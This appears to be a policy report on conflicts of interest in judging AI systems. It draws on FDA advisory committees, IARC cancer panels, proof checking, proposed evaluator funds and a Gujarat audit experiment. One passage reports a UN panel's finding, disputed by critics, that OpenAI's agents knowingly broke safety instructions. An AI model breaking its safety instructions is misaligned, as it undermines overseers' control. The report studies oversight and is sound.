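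Someone who "financed" an AI company may have donated to it or invested in it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and someone who only donated to it has no shares that would gain value from a favorable report. Anthropic has raised its money mainly from investors, who hold such shares. A useful declaration would therefore state the donor's current stake in the company, the size of the grant to the institute, and the grant's share of the institute's budget.

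Donors can influence panels, as they can evaluators, simply by funding researchers who share their outlook, such as a fear that AI could be catastrophic. Funding researchers with that fear would push a panel toward alarming conclusions about AI in general, whereas a stake in OpenAI would push it toward lenient conclusions about OpenAI.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's September brief, by concentrating on "loss of control", treated a company's carelessness as a technical mystery and played down legal liability. On their account, a frightening story about the model was also convenient for its maker. The brief was harder on OpenAI than this suggests, since the panel found that someone had overlooked basic security and traced the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices". Its emphasis could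 also reflect what the members sincerely believe. In July, Tucker and colleagues had noted that the priorities of the panel's first report resembled the research agendas of some prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt.

Recusal is a poor remedy for this kind of influence. If the panel excluded everyone whose institute had received money from a safety-minded donor, it could lose many of the people who study AI risk outside companies. Publishing the grants and appointing members with different research agendas would do more good and lose fewer experts.

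Recusal works much better for conflicts that come from employment. No panel member's biography lists OpenAI as an employer, but Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring, and Google and Meta compete with it. The panel could have asked its members from those three companies not to work on the brief and still had 37 people to write it. The case for recusing the Microsoft employee is the weakest, since that member runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems and probably has nothing to do with OpenAI.

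One person's career can include both kinds of tie. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI program at the charity Longview Philanthropy before heading Guidelight, an organization in the AI evaluation field.

The governments that nominate panel members also have interests. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Even if four-fifths of the panel had no company ties, the public might still wonder about those governments' influence.

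### What a proof checker settles

In November 2026, two groups of outside specialists judged mathematical results that laboratories' models had produced. The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A committee of five, including Douglas and Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

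Who chose and paid the members of such panels would normally matter a great deal, but it hardly matters for judging whether the proofs are correct, because both laboratories supplied proofs that a computer can check. They used languages such as Lean, in which the author writes every definition and step unambiguously. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each step. Anyone with the files can run it, and the result is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or what they stand to gain.

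People still have to check that the formal statement means what its title suggests. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can look familiar but mean something else. The Yang–Mills proof is harder to check because a physicist has to decide what it takes for a theory to "exist". A mathematical object could satisfy the general axioms for a quantum theory of fields without being Yang–Mills theory. A reviewer who wanted OpenAI to succeed might accept a definition that was slightly too weak, but the definition is a short part of the file, and other experts can read it.

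Practical consequences depend much more on judgment. Anthropic's main result was a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. This means that for a problem of size n the number of steps grows no faster than about

2^((log₂ n)^c)

for some constant c. Suppose n is 1,024, so that log₂ n is 10. If c is 2, the attack takes about 2^100 steps, which is far too many for any existing machine but vastly fewer than the 2^1024 of a plain exponential attack. If c is 3, it takes about 2^1000 steps and is nearly as hopeless as the exponential one. These values of c are only illustrations, but a proof checker would certify either algorithm as quasi-polynomial. It wouldn't tell a bank whether to replace its software.

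In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards based on lattices, but expected the attack to improve. It advised organizations to keep moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. The finding about the two standards follows largely from the mathematics, while the forecast and the advice rest on experience.

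People outside Anthropic also have a stake in a panel's verdict on whether someone has broken ML-KEM. The specialists who know ML-KEM best include its designers, who would have a subject conflict of their own if they served on the panel. The US standards agency, NIST, has one too, and it announced in December that it remained confident in its standards. NIST is probably right, since the review group had reached the same view, but its announcement alone would be weaker evidence than a similar one from an agency that had chosen different codes.

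### Who gets the credit

The Yang–Mills committee accepted OpenAI's proof but criticized how the company had presented it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

Lean can't detect missing credit, because its kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, not where the ideas came from. A reviewer has to know the literature, recognize an argument in an unfamiliar form and judge how much of the achievement it accounts for. An OpenAI employee would have an obvious motive to judge that share small, while a physicist whose own work had gone uncredited would have a motive to judge it large. The physicist might also be the person best able to spot the omission.

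The committee's criticism embarrassed OpenAI even as the committee accepted the company's result, so the members are unlikely to have made it to please OpenAI. The criticism also makes the committee's other judgments, such as how important the result is, somewhat more believable. The criticism would be less reassuring if the members had claims to the earlier work themselves. Even a panel that reviews a fully checked proof should therefore publish its members' ties to the authors, the company and the research the proof builds on.

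### Why most safety claims can't be checked this way

A laboratory usually can't show that its model is safe by submitting a proof for a computer to check. A proof checker such as Lean needs an exact statement, and nobody has an exact definition of "gives meaningful help to someone making a weapon". A mathematician could list forbidden sentences and perhaps prove that a small model never produces them. But the model might give the same help in other words, and a harmless chemistry lesson might contain one of the sentences.

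Safety claims also depend on facts about the world, such as how determined attackers are, what they already know, and whether staff follow the security rules. Laboratories have to estimate these from tests and experience, and even simple tests leave much uncertainty. If a model fails with probability p on each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, the usual upper limit when testers have seen no failures. After 3,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

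Reviewers then have to interpret the evidence, and they may disagree even with full access to the same logs. The UN panel took the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents as evidence that the agents had knowingly broken safety instructions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson replied that such text shows only which output is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should infer intentions from it. The panel said it used words like "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behavior, but its critics found passages that seemed to go further.

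Some parts of a safety case can be checked much like a proof. A laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, so that an inspector with access to its servers could confirm that customers are using the same version. Outsiders could recalculate a report's statistics if they had the raw results. These checks would settle factual disputes, such as whether a university team tested the wrong version of a model, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether the laboratory ran the right tests. In July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but also relied heavily on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers. A panel with no company employees would have the same problem if it used the same evidence.

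## Drug and cancer-hazard panels that need industry experts

Medicine has had longer than AI to work out how a panel can learn from company experts without letting them decide. When a regulator considers a new drug, or a health agency asks whether a chemical causes cancer, many of the people who know the product best work for its maker or have taken the maker's money. Several panels in these fields treat such experts as conflicted but still use them, and the panels differ in how much of the work they let these experts do.

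### FDA committees and their waivers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. It consults more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts, which meet in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve a product. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), standing members generally serve as "special government employees". This makes them subject to the federal conflict law, which doesn't cover NIH's grant reviewers. The law bars them from meetings that could affect their own finances or, for example, a spouse's. Before each meeting, they report any investments, jobs, consulting work and grants linked to the topic. FDA staff then decide which ties are conflicts, relying entirely on what members disclose.

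FDA can recuse a conflicted member or grant a waiver. The law allows a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. NIH can waive a real conflict only if it lacks alternatives and the conflict is weak. FDA needs only one of its two grounds, so it could in principle waive a large conflict for someone it badly needed.

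Until October 2007, a stricter law barred members of drug committees from voting on a matter if they or their immediate family could gain financially from the advice (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The government could waive the ban to get essential expertise, but not when the member's own scientific work was involved. Inventors therefore could not vote on their own inventions, however rare their knowledge. The same limit on waivers would suit an engineer asked to judge a model they helped build.

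Under the U.S. Code, FDA must publicly post the type and size of a committee member's financial interest, and its reasons for granting a waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. If it learns of the interest late, it has until the day of the meeting. In January 2025, for example, a committee discussed an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. FDA posted the waiver 18 days ahead, explaining that it needed the member's expertise and that the stock made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate.

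Waivers are uncommon. Between June 2018 and the end of the 2024 fiscal year, FDA sent 2,566 invitations to members of 17 drug committees that don't specialize in opioids, according to GAO. These led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers. The cancer drug committee received 24 of the waivers, but even there FDA more often did without the conflicted expert, with 57 recusals.

FDA discloses less about weaker ties. When a tie only makes a member look partial, FDA can authorize the member to take part without telling the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, report that FDA issues such authorizations at 27 percent of meetings and has never posted one. FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally forbid posting them. In 2019 the agency also withdrew its ten-step guide to judging financial conflicts,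 and it had not replaced the guide by March 2026. Outsiders can read why FDA granted a particular waiver, but they can't tell whether it holds every member to the same standard.

### Industry seats and the 2025 decision

FDA's drug committees may also include one non-voting member who represents industry. The conflict rules don't apply to this person, whose job is to speak for an interest. But under federal law, the representative must not be directly affected by the matters before the committee. The company whose drug is under review can't fill the seat and presents its case separately.

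In April 2025, FDA announced that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members "where statutorily allowed". Commissioner Martin Makary called their membership a "cozy relationship" that worried many Americans. Company employees could still attend meetings, present their views and fill seats that the law reserves for industry. FDA would also allow rare exceptions when only a company employee has the necessary scientific expertise.

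The decision probably changed little. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* pointed out that the company representatives had no vote and that a 1997 law requires industry involvement. One expert told Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025) that it was "an announcement of nothing". Another researcher feared that FDA would fill the vacant seats with less qualified people who agreed with the administration. In March 2026, GAO still said that the opioid committees could include a non-voting industry member, and noted that the law requires one on certain committees.

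### Specialists who inform but don't evaluate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to judge how strong the evidence is that a substance or activity can cause cancer. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) requires working group members to have no conflict of interest. IARC may also bring in a few "invited specialists", who have critical knowledge but a conflict serious enough to bar them from the evaluation.

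Invited specialists join the discussions, but they can't chair a meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. They may help draft only the part on exposure, which describes how people use a substance and how much of it reaches them. A pesticide maker's chemist may know better than anyone how farmers apply the product, and can explain this without judging whether the product causes tumors.

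The division is imperfect because the exposure section also reviews how well the most important human studies measured exposure. If a specialist persuaded the group that a study had measured it badly, the group would give that study's cancer findings less weight, so facts about how people use a product can affect the verdict as much as opinions about the verdict.

About two months before a meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that anyone who knows of an undeclared conflict can report it. The participant list for one pesticide meeting, posted in draft in September (IARC, 2025), discloses that one person worked for Bayer, which made some of the products under review. The UN's AI panel publishes nothing comparable about its members.

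IARC's *List of Participants* for a 2025–26 review of lung cancer screening shows how the agency distinguishes between different industry ties. IARC asked about interests from the past four years and disregarded shareholdings of $1,000 or less. A doctor whose hospital unit received research money from several diagnostics companies was an invited specialist, while an employee of Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners, was only an observer. Observers can speak when the chair invites them but do not draft any text.

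The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complains that IARC limits experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status, apparently because it assumes they all have conflicts of interest. The complaint would be fair if IARC turned away a company scientist with no stake in the substance under review. It is weaker when the scientist's employer sells the substance, because that is a conflict of interest even if the scientist is honest.

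### Discussion without a vote, and unavoidable conflicts

American cardiology guideline panels let a member with a conflict of interest discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. This suits panels that make dozens of recommendations, because a doctor who consults for the maker of a heart valve may have no stake in the advice on blood pressure and can still vote on that.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, may appoint a committee member with a conflict of interest if they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly. As a safeguard, they must decide before the appointment that they can't find the same expertise in somebody without the conflict. Once appointed, the person helps write the conclusions like any other member.

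IARC's rules make the most sense if a conflicted expert would distort the interpretation of evidence, while the cardiologists' rules make the most sense if the main danger is the final vote. The National Academies' approach relies more on the other members, who know about the conflict and can challenge the conflicted expert.

### How committee members with company ties vote

Because FDA committees vote publicly, researchers can check whether members with company ties vote differently. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but FDA recused members in only about 1 percent of cases. Of the 110 meetings about specific products, 76 included a yes-or-no vote usable in the study.

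The study compared conflicted and unconflicted voters at the same meeting, so that a good drug's popularity wouldn't distort the result. People with any company tie were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug, but the effect came from those with ties to competitors, who were 20 percent more likely to vote for it. Only 11 meetings were usable for ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, and the estimate was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

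Removing every conflicted voter would have made the vote less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but it would not have reversed any result. The result might have been different at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, held just after the study period. Voters who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent among the other voters. Without the conflicted voters, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

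FDA objected that a panel member with ties to a drug's competitor votes against that competitor's interest by voting for the drug. It commissioned a larger analysis, covering meetings up to early 2008 and including medical devices and biological products. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, found no evidence that a financial interest increased votes in favor of that interest. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue FDA over disclosure, and FDA was defending its own committees.

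FDA's reading may also be too simple. A company with a similar drug in development could welcome a rival's approval, because it shows what evidence the agency will accept.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), the largest of these three studies, analyzed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 drug meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none.

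The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converts the results into probabilities of 52 percent for members overall, 63 percent for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84 percent for those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor. The last group had 4.97 times the odds of members without ties, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Starting from 52 percent, the odds are 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by 4.97 gives about 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of 5.4/6.4, or 84 percent.

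The table compares the main results of Lurie and colleagues with Pham-Kanter's. A figure above 1 means members with the tie were more likely to favor the drug. Odds ratios look larger than relative risks when the event is common, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Tie | Meetings in 2001–2004 (relative risk) | Meetings in 1997–2011 (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74, not significant | 1.49 if the member had ties only to the sponsor |
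| Competitor | 1.20 | No detectable bias |
| Both sponsor and competitor | Not analyzed separately | 1.16, not significant |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | Not analyzed separately | 4.97 |

The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the journal that published Pham-Kanter's study, reports that committee members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks only for it were more likely to vote in its favor. Members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favor the sponsor than members without ties.

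These results suggest that an AI panel should worry more about a professor funded only by Laboratory A than about one with grants from A and several rivals, who would still have other funding after displeasing A. However, a professor funded by the whole industry may still share its general outlook, and comparing votes on one company's product might not reveal that.

### What the votes can't show

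Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, because drug companies, like AI laboratories, can pick advisers who already agree with them. The 84 percent figure may partly measure how well companies do this.

Like the NIH reviewers Li studied, these voters had passed a conflict check, so the studies may underestimate the effect of money. Neither study measured how a sponsor's employees would vote, because those employees can't vote. An engineer with a salary and shares from Laboratory A has a much stronger tie than the advisers Pham-Kanter studied.

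A vote count also cannot show who was right. If advisers to the sponsor understood the drug better, their extra support might have corrected other members' excessive caution. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader one. They found stronger evidence that members' expertise affected their votes.

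A 2007 law limited the number of waivers FDA could grant, until Congress removed the cap in 2012. Cooper and Golec found that the law sharply lowered the average expertise of committee members and, unexpectedly, increased votes for approval. A rule against conflicted experts can therefore make a panel more lenient toward companies if it removes the experts most able to find fault. Cooper and Golec studied financial ties, which resemble a laboratory employee's conflict of interest more than the intellectual closeness Li measured does.

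*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on how conflicts relate to members' votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at meetings. Those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony.

### Steering a panel without a vote

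Those speakers had no vote, yet drug companies paid some of them to travel to the meetings, presumably because they expected the testimony to help. A non-voting expert on the panel has more opportunity to influence it than those speakers did. Kanter and Mankowitz quote FDA as saying that "the main impact each member provides" is a contribution to the discussion. If so, a conflicted member who loses the vote keeps most of their influence.

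Speaking order may also affect how a panel votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members assigned to speak later were significantly more likely to be in the minority. One explanation is that the first speakers draw others toward their view. If so, a non-voting expert who spoke first might affect the result more than a voting member who spoke last.

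There is some evidence against the worry that conflicted members sway the rest of a committee. Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with a larger share of conflicted members were more favorable to drugs overall, and found no relationship. But they had data on only 76 meetings, and votes would have varied anyway because the committees considered very different drugs.

A chair could reduce the risk by asking members to write down their provisional views on the published evidence before the conflicted expert speaks. If several members later changed their minds, the chair could ask which of the expert's statements persuaded them and whether anyone had checked them. The expert should leave before the panel discusses its verdict.

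### Facts that only the expert knows

Leaving the room doesn't help if the panel's verdict depends on a fact it can't check. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a university team tested an outdated version of Laboratory A's model. The engineer then tells the panel that it did. If this is true, the engineer would certainly mention it. If it is false, the engineer might still believe and assert it, out of loyalty or wishful thinking, with probability b. The panel's new estimate should be

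0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b).

If b is 10 percent, the estimate rises to 81 percent. If b is 50 percent, it rises only to 46 percent. If the engineer would make the claim regardless of the facts, it stays at 30 percent. The panel doesn't know b, so members could reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same sentence.

Taking away the engineer's vote barely changes b, because the engineer still wants the university's finding to fail. b does change if the engineer expects the panel to check the claim against A's server records, because the engineer then has a good reason to look up the answer first.

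Checking an industry expert's claims is easier in medicine. IARC's working groups judge mainly published studies, which every member can read, and FDA's own scientists examine a company's trial data before the committee meets. If an invited specialist misdescribed a study, others in the room could notice. A panel on AI may have nothing to check an engineer's account against unless it can demand the laboratory's records, as the EU's scientific panel can through the European Commission.

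When the panel can't check an engineer's claim, it could write its conclusion twice, once accepting the claim and once ignoring it. If the two conclusions agree, the engineer's conflict of interest hardly matters. If they differ, the report should tell readers that the verdict depends on an unchecked claim by someone who works for the model's maker.

### The engineer from Laboratory A

Suppose a government panel has to decide whether the university team was right that A's model fails the safety test. The table shows what the engineer could do under each arrangement.

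| Arrangement | The engineer's part | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| FDA voting member | Discusses and votes, but only with a waiver | The agency publishes the interest and its reasons |
| FDA company presenter | Argues Laboratory A's case in public | Everyone knows whom the engineer represents |
| IARC invited specialist | Answers questions and may describe how people use the model | No part in interpreting the tests or reaching the verdict |
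| Cardiology panelist | Joins the whole discussion | No vote on findings that affect A |
| National Academies member | Does everything other members do | The conflict must be unavoidable and public |

An FDA-style waiver would be hard to justify. The engineer's interest is too large to waive as minor, and the panel could usually get the same facts by calling the engineer as a witness, which weakens the case that it needs the engineer's vote. The non-voting industry seat wouldn't work either, because the verdict directly affects company A. In that seat, the engineer could speak openly for the company but would have a duty to present its side and might not volunteer facts that hurt it.

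The cardiology rule loses most of its value when a panel has only one question to answer, because the engineer would be present for the entire debate and miss only the vote. If the panel were rating models from several companies, A would also have an interest in seeing its rivals do badly, so a sensible version of the rule would bar the engineer from voting on any of the ratings. The engineer could then only take part in the discussion, as on the single-question panel.

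If the panel applies the National Academies' test honestly, A's engineer is an unavoidable choice only when no former employee, outside evaluator or academic could explain the model well enough. Even then, the panel would have to show that it needed the engineer as a member, because it could often get the same information by questioning the engineer for an afternoon.

IARC's arrangement fits the engineer best. The engineer could draft an account of which versions A had released, who could use them and which safety filters each one had. This is the nearest equivalent to IARC's exposure section, and others could check much of it against A's records. Members without ties to A would decide whether the university's test was sound and how much the failure mattered. They should be especially careful with the engineer's answer about which version the team had tested, since that could decide the case.

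## Proposals to separate evaluators from the companies they judge

METR and other outside evaluators work inside laboratories at the laboratories' invitation, and this will probably remain the usual arrangement for some time. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. Auditors hired this way are still suppliers to the companies they audit.

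Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies competed to be lenient even though the government had designated them.

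An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who gives it access to the model and who can end the work. The main proposals would have someone other than the company select the evaluator and often pay it. Access is harder to make independent of the company, because the model runs on computers that the company controls.

### A clearinghouse or a common fund

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system and could no longer choose the auditor they expected to be most lenient. But companies could also stay out, and those that expected a bad report would have the most reason to do so. The opt-in fee would work better if large customers or insurers required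 a clearinghouse audit.

The clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence on them has grown, so it wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. But an administration that can pressure an agency could probably also pressure a clearinghouse under direct government oversight. It might steer difficult audits away from auditors it disliked, or go easy on a company it favored.

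Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested a fund that companies could start without a new law. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion.

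Cost is therefore a weak objection for the largest companies. If an evaluator and their computing power cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), even $10 million would pay for 20 people, several times as many as METR placed in Anthropic's offices. Basing the fee on capital spending is more questionable. Laboratories that rent computing power may have little capital spending, so a cloud company could pay much more than a laboratory with a more dangerous model. A fee based on the computing power used for training would avoid this.

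Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly, but the companies could stop contributing if they disliked its choices. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and no one can end a member's contract without the trustees' consent. Meta therefore can't easily punish an individual member for an unwelcome decision, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

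Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. A public or standalone body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, then select and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern the administrator. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't name a replacement.

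The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures would also create bias. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. If the administrator gave a sensitive job to a timid evaluator, a second team could check the work. The reserve helps protect against capture if someone other than the administrator can request the second check.

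The proposal's main precedent is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which the companies must fund by law. Kalkar and three colleagues would go further than accounting does, because those companies still choose their own auditors. They acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and people who work in evaluation would benefit from a steady source of money. This interest is a reason to examine the details, particularly the size of the fees, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with rating agencies.

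### Evaluators who meet EU standards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

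The European Commission's AI Office is working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean for evaluators. In July 2026, it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organizations, who suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, stated that evaluators should be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. The office described its views as provisional.

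According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the requirements concern evaluators engaged by the developers. A score could exclude obviously dependent evaluators, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of those that passed, which was also the problem with the designated rating agencies.

Strict scoring could backfire while there are few evaluators. Suppose six organizations can test a model for biological risks, and four become ineligible because of fees, shares or recent jobs. If the other two are busy, the company can say it made reasonable efforts and use the exception. The AI Office could prevent this by keeping a list of available evaluators and requiring a company to approach all of them before using the exception.

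Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of the EU's scientific panel, and can require the developer to give them access. The company can't choose or dismiss these experts. But this is a power to investigate particular cases, and the office would need many more staff to use it for every release.

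*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes the wider tradeoff. Government institutes can handle classified information and don't depend on the companies for business, but much of the expertise is in the private sector. The memo cites a comparison of nine auditing systems, in which public bodies tended to be more involved when the risks were high and the information sensitive. But too much public involvement could make a system less efficient.

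The next table compares the proposals with the usual arrangement. "Not specified" means that the proposal's main recommendations don't assign the power to anyone.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires an auditor | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Federation of American Scientists | Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Not specified | Not specified |
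| Koivula and Tlaie | Fund | Companies, perhaps with donors | Company, but it would face sanctions for retaliating | Not specified |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Fund administrator | Companies, by law | Company, with a binding arbitrator for disputes | Not specified, though an evaluator can lose its official status |
| EU code of practice | Company, within the EU's requirements | Usually the company | Company, which promises adequate access | Probably the company |
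| EU AI Office investigation | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Company, on the Commission's demand | Commission |

### What the law should require

Even an independent auditor achieves little if companies don't have to use one or if the audit covers the wrong thing. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will designate evaluators, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. A developer there might still replace a critical auditor, but it couldn't stop being audited.

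The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what the auditors examine. The center, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

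Letting a company set the scope of its own audit can create a conflict of interest, even when the auditor is honest. If Laboratory A limits an audit to biological weapons, the auditor could give it a clean report while its model leaks customers' data. A clearinghouse that chooses the auditor but lets the company set the questions wouldn't solve this problem. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems and risks need an audit, and that each report be required to list what the evaluator didn't examine.

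The center distinguishes several designs, including audits of particular uses, a group of certified assessors, a single testing body, and government approval before release. A single body would stop companies from choosing the most lenient assessor, but if a company or political party gained control of it, no other assessor could contradict it. Several assessors under one assigning body would provide some protection if the public could see how often each one found problems.

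### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for no longer letting companies choose and pay their evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some industrial plants there were required to have audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years.

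The experiment included 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system and the rest kept the old one, according to 3ie, an organization that funds and publishes evaluations of development programs. The researchers changed several things at once for the plants in the new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
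- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, according to 3ie. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they no longer expected auditors to hide it from the regulator.

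The old auditors knew how to measure what came out of a chimney, but their reports were wrong, mainly because the plants were their customers. Teaching them better methods would probably have improved the reports much less than changing who hired them. An AI evaluator that wants another contract has a similar reason to be lenient, however good its tests are.

The results don't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment may have mattered most, or auditors may have become honest mainly because someone might recheck their work. Most of the AI proposals borrow the central pool and third-party assignment but give less attention to rechecking, so they may neglect the change that mattered most. The reserve proposed by Kalkar and colleagues comes closest to the full Gujarat system.

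### Why the result may not carry over

Much of an AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, which a second team can usually repeat and compare with a legal limit. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup varied widely with the method of analysis, so a second evaluator could reach a different number without proving that METR had done anything wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating even a standard test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to provide.

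Weak checks require heavier penalties. Suppose an evaluator would gain g by going easy on a company, perhaps through a future job, and a check would expose this with probability q. If exposure costs the evaluator L, honesty pays when

q × L > g.

If the fund rechecks one evaluation in five and a check detects half of the lenient reports, the chance of catching a lenient report, q, is 10 percent. To deter an evaluator who could gain $100,000 from leniency, the potential loss would then have to exceed $1 million. Pollution inspectors can raise q by taking more measurements, and the fund could raise it in AI by requiring companies to keep a frozen copy of each tested model so that a second team can rerun the tests months later.

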